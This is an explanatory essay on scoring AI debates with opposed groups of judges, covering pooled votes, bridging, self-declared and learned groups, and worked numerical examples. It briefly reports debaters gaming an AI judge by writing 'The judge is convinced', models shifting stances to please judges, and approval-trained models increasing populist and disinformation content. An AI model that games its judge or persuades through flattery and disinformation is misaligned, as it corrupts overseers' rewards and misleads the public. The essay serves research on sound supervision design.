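# Scoring AI Debates Across Opposed Groups of Judges: How to Define the Groups and Combine Their Verdicts

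## Why the choice of groups and scoring rule matters in a debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two systems argue against each other, a judge decides which did better, and the winner earns a reward that shapes how it argues in later debates. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method with a single human judge, and one careful judge may be enough for a question with a right answer. Political and moral questions are harder because people are already divided into camps over them. The verdict then depends on who is judging, and a debater can win by pleasing the camp with more judges.

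Some designs try to prevent this by scoring a debater on how well it does with opposed groups of judges at once. The designer must decide what counts as a group, what each judge records, and how to combine the groups' verdicts into one score.

### How a debate runs

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning.

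Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, Bob recommends Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know any of this beforehand, because each debater had a motive to bring up whatever the other left out. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. If it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

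Alice and Bob picked their own answers, but most later experiments assign the sides. From here on, "debater" means an AI system that argues an assigned side.

Researchers now train models on such verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge is an AI model and its verdict supplies the reward. A debater trained without an opponent learned tricks aimed at the judge, such as writing "The judge is convinced" into its own argument. This kind of training reinforces whatever moves the verdict, whether or not it is a good argument, so how the designer computes the verdict strongly affects what the model learns.

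### Judges who start out divided

Irving and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty when they discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs. They also noted that a reader could accept debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it for complex moral questions. Even so, political questions appeared early in the literature. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists a choice between two immigration policies among the questions that debaters might argue, along with systems of equations and where to have dinner.

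One remedy that Irving and colleagues suggest for belief bias is a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. This helps when judges err independently, but it does much less to correct for a loyalty that most of them share.

An invented example shows why, and later sections rescore the same numbers under other rules. One hundred judges, 60 from the Left and 40 from the Right, read a debate on immigration policy. Before it starts, 60% of the Left judges and 30% of the Right judges agree with the side that one of the debaters has to argue. That debater can choose among three arguments:

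- a one-sided argument, which appeals to values that Left judges hold and treats everyone else as a fool or a bigot;
- an even argument, which starts from premises that most judges in both groups accept and excites nobody very much;
- a strong but uneven argument, which has real force with both groups but lands much harder on the Left.

The share of a group's judges who side with the debater after the debate is that group's support rate, written a(Left) or a(Right).

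| | Left (60 judges) | Right (40 judges) | All 100 judges pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the debate | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Support after the one-sided argument | 95% | 15% | 63% |
| Support after the even argument | 62% | 58% | 60.4% |
| Support after the strong but uneven argument | 90% | 50% | 74% |

Some of these rates do not give a whole number of judges (62% of 60 is 37.2), so they are best read as averages over many such debates.

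### What a pooled vote rewards

A pooled vote counts every judge once, whatever the judge's group. With these group sizes:

pooled support = 0.6 × a(Left) + 0.4 × a(Right)

Pooled support weights each group by its share of the panel, so a point of support gained on the Left adds 0.6 points to the total and a point lost on the Right subtracts 0.4. The debater therefore benefits from any argument that loses less than 1.5 points on the Right for each point it gains on the Left. The one-sided argument gains 35 points on the Left, which adds 21 to the total, and loses 15 on the Right, which subtracts 6. Pooled support rises from 48% to 63%, even though the debater loses half of their original support on the Right.

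The even argument wins a majority in both groups but scores lower in the pooled vote than the one-sided argument, at 60.4%. A debater who has only those two arguments and wants to win a pooled vote will pick the one-sided one. The strong but uneven argument beats both, so a pooled vote does not always push debaters towards the worst option. The problem arises when a debater has no argument that strong, which may happen often on a bitterly contested question.

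The formula also allows the debater to court the Right. Of the judges who begin opposed to the debater, 28 are on the Right and 24 are on the Left, so the Right has slightly more votes to win even though it is the smaller group. The better target depends on how easily each group changes its mind. If belief bias makes Left judges easier to persuade on this question, a debater trained on pooled votes will focus on them.

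Adding judges makes the incentive steeper. If one judge drawn at random decides the debate, the debater's chance of winning equals its pooled support, p. If three judges drawn independently decide by majority, the chance is 3p² − 2p³, or about 69% for the one-sided argument, 65% for the even one and 83% for the strong but uneven one. As the panel grows, the chance of winning approaches 100% for any argument with pooled support above 50%. If all 100 judges vote and the majority decides, a debater can win with the votes of 51 Left judges and none from the Right.

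The evidence so far suggests that AI debaters would respond to this incentive, though it comes from somewhat different settings. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models which side of a subjective question, often a moral dilemma, they would rather defend. The models had already shown which answer they favoured. When told about a judge whose outlook clashed with that answer, they frequently switched to the side that suited the judge. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched. Even a debater with an assigned side can choose its arguments to suit the judge.

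In the same experiments, when both sides spoke at once, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a given question went to the same stance, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs. Some stances may also have been easier to defend, since the questions included dilemmas with a fairly obvious answer, so the figure is probably an upper bound on the effect of priors.

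Training a model to win majority approval can also increase its use of populist rhetoric and disinformation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write pairs of campaign messages for political candidates, showed each pair to 20 simulated voters, and trained the models on the message most voters preferred. A Llama model that was also trained to predict the voters' comments beat its untrained version in 54.9% of contests, 4.9 points above an even split. The share of its messages with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%, and the share with disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. The paper's abstract pairs the 4.9-point gain with relative increases of 12.5% in populism and 22.3% in disinformation, but those increases came from a different model, which gained 2.4 points. The simulated voters had a mix of personalities and did not form two camps, so the study does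 not show a model siding with the larger faction.

That second problem is familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example with the same 60/40 split. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average becomes direct. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that a single model of what raters want favours the dominant groups. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured the gap between groups in a small controlled setting. With pooled preferences, accuracy was 15.9 percentage points higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served.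 Learning the groups' preferences separately cut the gap to 9.6 points and raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%.

Debate can have this fault too. Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict their verdicts and using it to score most of the debates. A predictor trained on pooled verdicts is much the same as the single reward model in RLHF.

### Summed confidence

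Some designs add up judges' confidence scores to decide the winner. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had six AI judges assess each of 60 policy debates. Each judge named a winner and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the side with the larger total won. Only 23 of the 60 verdicts were unanimous, so the method of combining judges could have affected the result in the other 37. Prasad and Nguyen thought the panel was too unreliable to support their main findings.

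On a panel of six, confidence has little effect on the result. The instructions reserved scores of 51 to 69 for a narrow victory and 90 to 100 for a decisive one. If the judges kept to that scale, four who were barely persuaded (at least 204 points) always outweighed two who were certain (at most 200), so confidence could decide only the seven three-against-three splits. On a panel of 100, confidence can matter much more. Forty completely certain judges contribute 4,000 points, while sixty barely persuaded ones contribute 3,060.

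When judges' confidence is summed, a debater can raise its total without changing anyone's mind, by making its existing supporters more confident. The larger group usually has more of these supporters. Ten extra points of confidence from every judge add 600 to the total if the judges are the 60 on the Left, and 400 if they are the 40 on the Right. So although summing confidence might seem to protect a smaller group with strong feelings, if anything it gives debaters a second way to gain from a one-sided argument.

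### Bridging, and the three decisions behind a score

The main alternative, called bridging, ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, which publishes a correction to a post only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Approval from usual opponents gives more information about an argument than approval from people who would have approved anyway, and rewarding it gives writers a reason to address readers outside their own camp. Bridging aims to help people on different sides understand and trust one another better, even if they still disagree. It does not guarantee truth, since opposed groups can share a mistake.

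A designer who applies this idea to debate has three decisions to make. One is how to group the judges. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, grouped them by their existing beliefs about COVID-19. A designer could also group them by political party, religion or region, or have software infer the groups from past votes.

Another is what each verdict records. Final agreement is a judge's position after the debate, while belief change is how far the judge moved, so measuring it also requires the judge's position beforehand. The live audiences in *Winning on the Merits* (2017), for instance, gave their opinions before and after each debate. The first row of the table is there for the same reason.

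The last decision is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the groups' verdicts into one score. The rule can pool all the votes, take the support rate of the least supportive group, multiply the groups' rates together, or fit a statistical model to the ratings.

Researchers can make each of these decisions independently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) sort judges by prior belief and question them before and after the debate, but combine each panel's verdicts by majority vote or by a vote weighted by confidence. They use the groups to analyse the results but not to calculate the score.

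A poor choice at one step can also undo a good choice at another. Suppose a designer splits the 100 judges by whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates. Each half would have roughly the same mix of Left and Right, and about 63% of each half would side with the debater after the one-sided argument. The argument would seem to have broad appeal, however carefully the designer combined the two halves' verdicts.

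## Groups based on what judges say about themselves

The simplest way to form opposed groups is to ask judges about themselves and sort them by their answers. Groups of this kind are "stipulated", because the designer decides in advance which answers define them. People use the word "ideology" for at least four different things that a designer might ask about:

- a self-placed label, which is the point a judge picks on a scale from liberal to conservative or from left to right;
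- party identification, which is the party a judge feels attached to;
- issue positions, which are a judge's answers to a battery of policy questions, often combined into one score;
- prior belief, which is a judge's view on the very question that the debaters are about to argue.

These tend to go together, but they divide the same people into different groups, so choosing whichever is quickest to ask for can change which argument wins.

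### Labels, parties and opinions

*Conflicted Conservatism* (Ellis and Stimson, 2012) reports that roughly one in three people in the United States who call themselves conservative hold liberal views on both economic and cultural issues. Ellis and Stimson doubt that these people simply misunderstand the words, because confusion should also produce many self-described liberals with conservative views, and there are almost none.

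If the 40 Right judges in the running example call themselves conservative and fit this pattern, about 13 of them would hold liberal views. On a typical economic question, a debater arguing the liberal side could win those 13 with the same arguments it uses on the Left. Its support rate on the Right would reach about 33% before it had persuaded anyone who disagreed, and this support would be scored as approval from opponents.

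The label is also a loose guide to party. *The Multiple Meanings of “Conservative”* (2010), a summary of the same research on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, divides conservatives into three types. "Constrained" conservatives, whose views match the label, are heavily Republican, but only 65% of "moral" conservatives backed George W. Bush in 2000.

The label misleads more on some topics than on others. Claassen, Tucker and Smith (2015), in *Ideological Labels in America*, asked 1,725 Americans for their position on each of 14 issues and then asked them to label that position. Positions that people called conservative were on the liberal side 22% of the time, and positions they called liberal were on the conservative side 14% of the time. Most of the liberal positions with conservative labels concerned education, Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for older people) and Social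 Security (the public pension), which are popular with nearly everyone. In a debate about cutting one of these programmes, self-described liberals and conservatives would hardly be opposed groups. The label probably works better for abortion or same-sex marriage, since few of these mismatches concerned cultural issues.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers code answers. They place someone who wants a little more money for schools on the liberal side of the scale, but that person may reasonably see nothing liberal about the view. The imbalance between conflicted conservatives and conflicted liberals is also less certain than Ellis and Stimson suggest. Popp and Rudolph, cited by Claassen and colleagues, used different measures and found slightly more conflicted liberals (13%) than conflicted conservatives (10%).

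Asking judges about specific issues gets closer to what they think, but the designer has to choose the questions and combine the answers into a score. Claassen and colleagues gave each liberal answer +1, each conservative answer −1 and each neutral answer 0, and counted anyone with a positive total as liberal. Under that rule, a person with eight liberal answers on economics and six conservative answers on culture counts as liberal, even in a debate about abortion. Such people are common because economic and cultural views are only weakly correlated (0.21 to 0.36 in the studies that Claassen and colleagues cite). The researchers also left out eight of the survey's 22 questions, on foreign policy and less prominent topics, and a different selection would change how some people are classified.

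Party identification is partly a sense of belonging to a group. People take cues from their party's leaders, so two groups of partisans can end up disagreeing about a policy that few of them had thought about before. A judge's party is therefore a good predictor of whom the judge will listen to, but a less reliable predictor of what the judge already thinks about a new question.

### The same judges sorted by prior belief

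Grouping judges by prior belief avoids most of these problems because it divides them on the issue being debated, and some debate experiments recruit judges this way. Such groups can still hide a party divide, as the running example shows.

Before the debate, 48 judges (36 Left and 12 Right) agree with the debater's side and 52 (24 Left and 28 Right) oppose it. We can rescore the three arguments by these prior beliefs if we assume that, within the Left and within the Right, all the judges who change their minds in response to an argument move in the same direction. The one-sided argument then wins over 21 of the 24 Left judges who opposed the debater's side and loses six of the 12 Right judges who agreed with it.

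| Support after the debate | Left (60) | Right (40) | Began in agreement (48) | Began opposed (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 95% | 15% | 87.5% | 40.4% |
| Even argument | 62% | 58% | 100% | 23.8% |
| Strong but uneven argument | 90% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The even argument appeals more broadly across Left and Right. But when judges are grouped by their prior beliefs, the one-sided argument does better among opponents, 40% to 24%, because it converts Left judges who disagreed about immigration but respond to an appeal to their own camp. The Right judges it insults are now spread across both groups, which makes them much harder to notice.

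Someone who mainly wants debaters to persuade doubters might accept this result. But if the aim is to reward arguments that persuade judges across party lines, prior belief alone is the wrong way to divide them into groups.

### Three sides in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

Sometimes it is hard to decide how many groups there are. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The organizers used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They thought that using only two sides might marginalize Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either.

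Each group first held its own dialogue, with around 100 people taking part in total. Around 120 then joined a shared dialogue. Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on one another's. The organizers selected statements that seemed to have support across the groups, used a language model to condense them, and put the results to a final vote of all participants.

The separate dialogues also revealed distinctions that a group label can't provide. Israeli Jewish participants named justifying the attack of October 7th as a line that the other side must not cross. Some of the people reviewing this worried that it would rule out any discussion of why the attack happened. They agreed that explaining the attack's causes was acceptable but justifying it was not. An AI debater trying to persuade both sides would need to know this distinction.

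The organizers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn people away to balance them, so they used what they call equal-power metrics, which do not depend on how many people each side sends. One is the lowest agreement rate on any side, which a later section covers as the minimum rule. The other two use participants' rankings of the statements. For the Dowdall score, a statement earns one point from each person who ranks it first, half a point for second place, a third for third place and so on. Konya and colleagues averaged the points within each side, then across the three sides. They also adapted instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, by averaging first-place shares across the sides in the same way.

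Averaging the groups equally makes a difference in the running example:

equal-power average = (a(Left) + a(Right)) / 2

With equal weights, the one-sided argument drops from 63% in the pooled vote to 55%, below the even argument, which stays at about 60%. The strong but uneven argument still leads with 70%. A debater can still raise its score by gaining support on the Left while losing it on the Right, as long as it loses less than one point on the Right for each point it gains on the Left. In the pooled vote, that limit was 1.5 points. The one-sided argument still raises the average 10 points above its level before the debate.

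Even when groups have equal power, each group's share also depends on how the designer defines the groups. Each group has half the weight in an average over two groups and a third in an average over three. If the organizers had put Palestinian citizens of Israel in either of the other groups, that group's larger numbers would have diluted their votes.

In the final vote, all ten published joint statements had at least 84% agreement on every side, and the five demands addressed to world leaders had at least 90%. Participants on every side ranked the demand for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Its Dowdall score was 0.88, while the other four demands scored 0.33 or less. But when the five demands are ranked by agreement on the side that agreed least, it comes fourth, with 92%. Agreement rates alone would not have shown how much more this demand mattered to participants than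 the others.

The message with 84% agreement was addressed to residents of the region and called for an end to occupation and settlement expansion. It had the lowest agreement of the ten, but it came second among the five messages to residents in the runoff ranking. Konya and colleagues warn that agreement across groups is easier to find for bland or abstract statements, so ranking by agreement may favour them. Rewarding debaters for such agreement therefore gives them a reason to be vague.

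These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. The participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered, and the organizers had screened the statements for likely agreement. Nobody was arguing an assigned side. Konya and colleagues withheld the separate results for each side to prevent anyone from using them to stir up division, so outsiders cannot tell which side supported a given statement least.

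### Identities chosen for effect in Northern Ireland

When a rule gives weight to declared identities, people may choose theirs to influence the outcome. This happened in the Northern Ireland Assembly in November 2001. Its members designate themselves as unionist (broadly, in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (broadly, in favour of a united Ireland) or other. To elect a First Minister and a Deputy First Minister, the Assembly needed majorities of all members voting, of the nationalists and of the unionists. The votes of "others" counted only towards the overall majority.

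On 2 November the candidates were David Trimble, a unionist, and Mark Durkan, a nationalist. Some unionists, including members of Trimble's own party, opposed him. Earlier that day the Women's Coalition, a small party that drew on both communities, had persuaded the Assembly to drop the waiting period for changing designation. Its two members, who had been "others", immediately became one unionist and one nationalist, according to the official report of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001). The candidates still lost by one unionist vote. In the Assembly's count, 72 of 102 members supported them, including all 38 nationalists who voted, but only 29 of 59 unionists did.

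Four days later the supporters tried again. They first changed the rules again to let members switch at once and switch back after seven days. Three members of the Alliance Party, which belonged to neither camp, then changed from "other" to unionist. They were Eileen Bell, Seán Neeson and the party's leader, David Ford. The Northern Ireland Assembly's report for 6 November records the votes just before and after they switched.

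| Vote | All members in favour | Nationalists in favour | Unionists in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November, election | 72 of 102 | 38 of 38 | 29 of 59 (49.2%) | Failed |
| 6 November, rule change | 70 of 99 | 38 of 38 | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | Passed |
| 6 November, election | 70 of 99 | 38 of 38 | 31 of 60 (51.7%) | Passed |

The same 70 members voted in favour both times on 6 November, and the same 29 voted against. Only three labels had changed, and any two of those changes would have been enough. The rule change could pass without a unionist majority because it needed a lower threshold of 40% support in each camp, so it was easier to change the labels than to win the vote they were meant to protect.

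Politicians argued fiercely over whether this was dishonest. Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party, which opposed Trimble, said that the only valid reason to redesignate was a genuine change of identity. Monica McWilliams of the Women's Coalition replied that people should be free to define themselves. In the Northern Ireland Assembly on 2 November, Ford refused to take part in any redesignation and objected that the rules made his party's votes count for less than other people's. When the Assembly debated redesignation again on 5 November, he supported it because the government and other parties had begun a review of the voting system. He later said that the three members had "saved" the institutions but that the party would not redesignate again (The Irish Times, *Blair meets Alliance leader*).

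Judges in an AI debate could do the same. Suppose ten Left judges who support the one-sided argument declare themselves to be on the Right. Support on the Right rises from 6 judges in 40 (15%) to 16 in 50 (32%), while support on the Left falls only from 95% to 94%. Raising support on the Right to half would take 28 such judges, so a few false labels matter most when the result is already close, as it was in Belfast.

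Judges can gain influence by lying about their group only if the scoring rule treats groups separately, because a pooled vote ignores labels. Protecting a smaller group therefore also gives judges more reason to pose as members of it. With equal weights for the two groups, one judge's vote moves the average by 1.25 points on the Right and by 0.83 points on the Left. Paid judges with no stake in the topic have less reason than politicians to lie for influence, but they may lie to get the work. If the places for Left judges are full, a Left judge could get a place by claiming to be on the Right.

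### Fixed labels and verified panels

One remedy is to fix labels before anyone knows what the vote will be about. Northern Ireland had a version of this rule until November 2001, under which a change of designation took 30 days and then lasted for the life of the Assembly. The rule failed because members could vote to remove it. A debate designer has more control and can record labels when judges sign up and refuse later changes.

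A label recorded early may have little to do with the question being debated. Prior belief is especially hard to record early, because asking about it reveals the topic. A designer could hide the question in a long questionnaire, like the survey behind Claassen and colleagues' work, which covered 22 issues. This takes more of the judges' time, and their answers may be out of date by the time of the debate.

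The other main remedy is to verify the labels. On 5 November Robinson proposed that a change of designation should count only if a majority of the new designation's existing members endorsed it. The Assembly rejected this by 70 votes to 29. If it had passed, the 29 unionists who opposed Trimble would have been a majority of the 57 unionists voting, and could have kept the Alliance members out. They might have had good grounds, since nobody thought that Ford had really become a unionist. But existing members with this power could also turn away sincere newcomers who would vote against them.

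An outside check avoids that problem. The law now allows members of the Assembly to change designation only when they join, leave or change a political party. A designer could check judges' labels against voter registration or answers to earlier surveys, but these records are incomplete, and using them requires knowing who the judges are. Konya and colleagues kept participation anonymous because people could be in danger if others learned their opinions. Judges who fear exposure may also give less honest verdicts, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

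Neither remedy helps judges who fit no group. There may be many of them. Claassen and colleagues cite research in which the most common response to the ideology question was "moderate" or "don't know". A score built only from a(Left) and a(Right) ignores these judges. The designer could count them in an overall total, as Northern Ireland does, or give them a group of their own, as Konya and colleagues did. Northern Ireland's arrangement is still disputed. In November 2026 the Social Democratic and Labour Party, a nationalist party, called for relying less on community designation in the long term, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026).

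### What debaters gain when labels are public

If debaters have access to the judges' labels, they can target the judges with identity cues, which are words, names or symbols that a group associates with its own side. Experiments by Carro and colleagues showed that AI debaters already adjust to a description of the judge. A label such as "conservative" or "Republican" is a short description of that kind, and any model's training data contains a great deal of material about it.

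In surveys, many self-described conservatives support more spending on schools or Medicare, and some already call that position conservative. A debater arguing for such spending could describe it as the conservative choice, or quote a Republican who favours it. Either might raise the position's support rate on the Right without giving anyone a better reason to agree. This is not always bad, because some judges may have dismissed a sound argument for sounding like the other party, and a familiar messenger could get them to listen.

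The danger is greater if each group watches a separate debate, because a debater can then flatter each group separately. When all the judges read the same transcript, a cue that pleases the Right may put off the Left, and a score that depends on both groups will reflect the lost support.

A debater trained over thousands of debates on panels with the same Left and Right groups will learn which cues those groups reward, even if the judges' labels are hidden from it. To prevent this, the designer would have to change the groups between debates, for instance by dividing judges by party in one and by religion in another. Scores from different debates would then be harder to compare.

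## Groups learned from how judges vote

Declared labels can be false, out of date or a poor fit for the question. A designer can instead infer the groups from past verdicts, since judges who keep siding with the same debaters probably share an outlook. Two large systems already work this way. Community Notes uses matrix factorization to place each rater on a line, and Polis, an online tool for public consultations, uses clustering to sort participants into separate groups.

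### Matrix factorization, worked by hand

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the Community Notes model under the programme's original name. To apply it to debate, we can treat each debater's case as an item that judges approve or reject. The model predicts every verdict as a sum:

predicted rating = global mean + judge leniency + item intercept + (judge factor × item factor)

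The global mean is the average rating across all judges and items. Leniency is a judge's general readiness to approve. The item intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for the judges' leniency and viewpoints, and a later section covers its use as a score. The last term, the product of the judge's factor and the item's factor, represents viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

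The software takes only the ratings as input and looks for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to them. Here is a table small enough to solve by hand, where 1 means the judge sided with the debater and 0 means the judge did not.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

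Half of the ratings are 1, so the global mean is 0.5. Each judge approves two of the four cases, so all four leniencies are zero. Everyone approves Case 3, which gives it an intercept of +0.5, and everyone rejects Case 4, which gives it −0.5. Cases 1 and 2 have average approval, so their intercepts are zero.

These numbers predict Cases 3 and 4 perfectly. For Cases 1 and 2 they always predict 0.5, but Ana and Ben rate Case 1 half a point higher and Case 2 half a point lower, while Carla and Dev do the reverse. The factors have to explain these errors.

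Suppose we guess that Ana's factor is +0.5 and everyone else's is 0. The item factors that best fit Ana's errors are then +1 for Case 1 and −1 for Case 2. We then keep those item factors and recompute the judges' factors. Ben's errors match Ana's, so his factor becomes +0.5, and Carla's and Dev's become −0.5. Every prediction is now exact, and the factors divide the judges into two groups that nobody had labeled.

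Real data are messier, so the software starts from small random numbers and adjusts them many times. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) made 300 passes through the data when they refitted the model to 212.9 million Community Notes ratings in *Two Fault Lines*. The software also penalizes large numbers so that a few ratings don't produce extreme estimates. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times heavier for intercepts than for factors, so the model explains approval by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing it to an item's general appeal.

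If we had started by guessing −0.5 for Ana, all the signs would have been reversed, with Ana and Ben at −0.5 and Carla and Dev at +0.5. The predictions would have been the same, because reversing the signs of both numbers in a product doesn't change the result. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, therefore warn against treating positive and negative values as named political camps. A designer who refits the model every week should check that the positive group still contains the same people.

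The axis also has no label. The table would look the same whether Ana and Ben were both on the Left, both religious or both fond of short answers. To find out what an axis measures, a researcher has to compare it with information from outside the ratings.

### Clustering in Polis

Participants in a Polis consultation vote on short statements, many of them written by other participants. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns the votes into opinion groups:

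1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It reduces each row to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants differ most. The result is a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
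3. It groups nearby participants with an algorithm called k-means. This places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats until little changes.
4. It tries between two and five groups and picks the number that best separates them, judging by how close participants are to their own group compared with the others.

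On the small table, this gives the same answer as matrix factorization. Everyone votes the same way on Cases 3 and 4, so those columns don't affect the map. Ana and Ben are at one point, and Carla and Dev are at another.

The methods differ more when some judges' views fall between those of the opposed groups. Matrix factorization can place a moderate judge near the middle of the line, whereas k-means has to assign that judge to a group. But some scoring rules, including the product rule that Polis uses, need a separate support rate for each group, so a designer who uses matrix factorization still has to decide where to divide the line.

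Polis also reports at least two groups even when participants are not much divided. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis consultations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. The result differed from the number Polis had reported in 42 cases, and was usually higher. Polis starts each update from the result of the last one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes.

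Neither set of groups is necessarily the right one. According to *Opinion Groups*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, there is no single right way to detect groups, and k-means finds only a limited range of patterns but is predictable and easy to interpret. That may be good enough for summarizing a consultation, but it is more worrying when the groups determine a reward, because a debater's score could depend on chance differences in timing. A designer could avoid the timing problem by clustering the judges once, from scratch, after all the votes are in.

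### Judges need a long record

Both methods need judges who have rated many of the same items. If Ana and Ben had read only Case 1, and Carla and Dev only Case 2, the table would contain only approvals and show no disagreement.

Wojcik and colleagues kept only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five. This cut the raters from 7,544 to 3,261 but kept more than three-quarters of the ratings. The programme later grew, but 28.9% of the 1.1 million people enrolled by March 2025 had still rated fewer than ten notes, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Even ten ratings may be too few to reveal the camps, since Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct peaks on the main axis only among raters with 50 or more.

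Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes, a minimum that is easy to reach when each vote takes seconds. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in the first session, and the median session lasted about four minutes. Debates take much longer to judge. If a judge needs 15 minutes to read and judge each one, ten debates take two and a half hours and 50 take more than twelve hours.

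### The cold start

A judge with no record starts at zero, because the penalty pulls every factor towards zero until there is enough evidence to move it. Suppose a new judge, Eve, always votes as Ana does. If we keep the item factors from the small table, her estimated factor is:

judge factor = sum of (item factor × leftover error) / (sum of squared item factors + penalty)

With a penalty of 2, chosen for illustration, Eve moves to 0.17 after one case as divisive as Case 1, to 0.25 after two and to 0.40 after eight, approaching Ana's 0.5. Cases like 3 and 4 don't move her because their item factors are zero. A judge could therefore judge a dozen debates and still look neutral if none of them divided the panel.

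Goyal and colleagues point out that this is a weakness as well as a safeguard. The method rewards approval that viewpoint can't explain, and a rater at zero appears to have no viewpoint, so newcomers' ratings have the most effect on an item's score.

The running example shows how much this can matter. We place the experienced Left judges at +0.5, the experienced Right judges at −0.5 and the new judges at 0. Ignoring penalties and leniency, we then fit a straight line through all 100 verdicts and use it to predict support from a judge in the middle.

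| Judges without a record | One-sided argument | Even argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Half of each group | 59.1% | 60.2% |
| Half of the Left, none of the Right | 67.2% | 60.6% |
| Everyone | 63.0% | 60.4% |

When the model includes every judge's position, the even argument wins by five points. When half of each group is new, that lead shrinks to about one point. If the new judges all come from the Left, the one-sided argument wins easily, because the model treats 30 loyal supporters as neutral judges who found it convincing. If every judge is new, the score is the same as the pooled vote that the method was supposed to replace.

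A panel recruited for three or four debates would stay near the bottom row of this table. Excluding judges without a record would help, but it might leave almost nobody on the panel.

Polis has the opposite problem. It fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. In a consultation with 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's data, someone with seven votes ends up about 4.3 times as far from the centre. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this correction may be too aggressive early on, because participants tend to see divisive statements first. A new judge might therefore look extreme after only a few verdicts.

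### Do learned groups follow the real division?

The case for learned groups is that they reflect how judges actually disagree and don't require anyone to declare a label. A self-described conservative who votes with the Left on public spending ends up near the Left, so their approval isn't counted as support from the Left's opponents. Judges who fit neither camp can sit in the middle and still count toward the score.

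There is good evidence that the method can find a country's main political divide on its own. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from which members of parliament the accounts followed. They checked whether an account's politics predicted which side of the learned axis the notes on its posts fell on. Given one note from each side, one could tell which was which from the accounts' politics about 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other.

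But Community Notes has a very large number of ratings, and about three-quarters of them concern politics. A debate panel may judge only a few dozen questions picked by one designer, and the axis then depends heavily on which questions the designer picks.

For example, suppose the small table also has four cases about religion. Ana and Carla approve two and reject the other two, while Ben and Dev do the reverse. Religion now explains more of the disagreement than politics does, so a one-axis model groups Ana with Carla and Ben with Dev. If Ana and Ben are on the Left and Carla and Dev are on the Right, each learned group is half Left and half Right. A partisan argument would then get the same support in both groups, as it did when the designer divided judges by odd and even birthdays.

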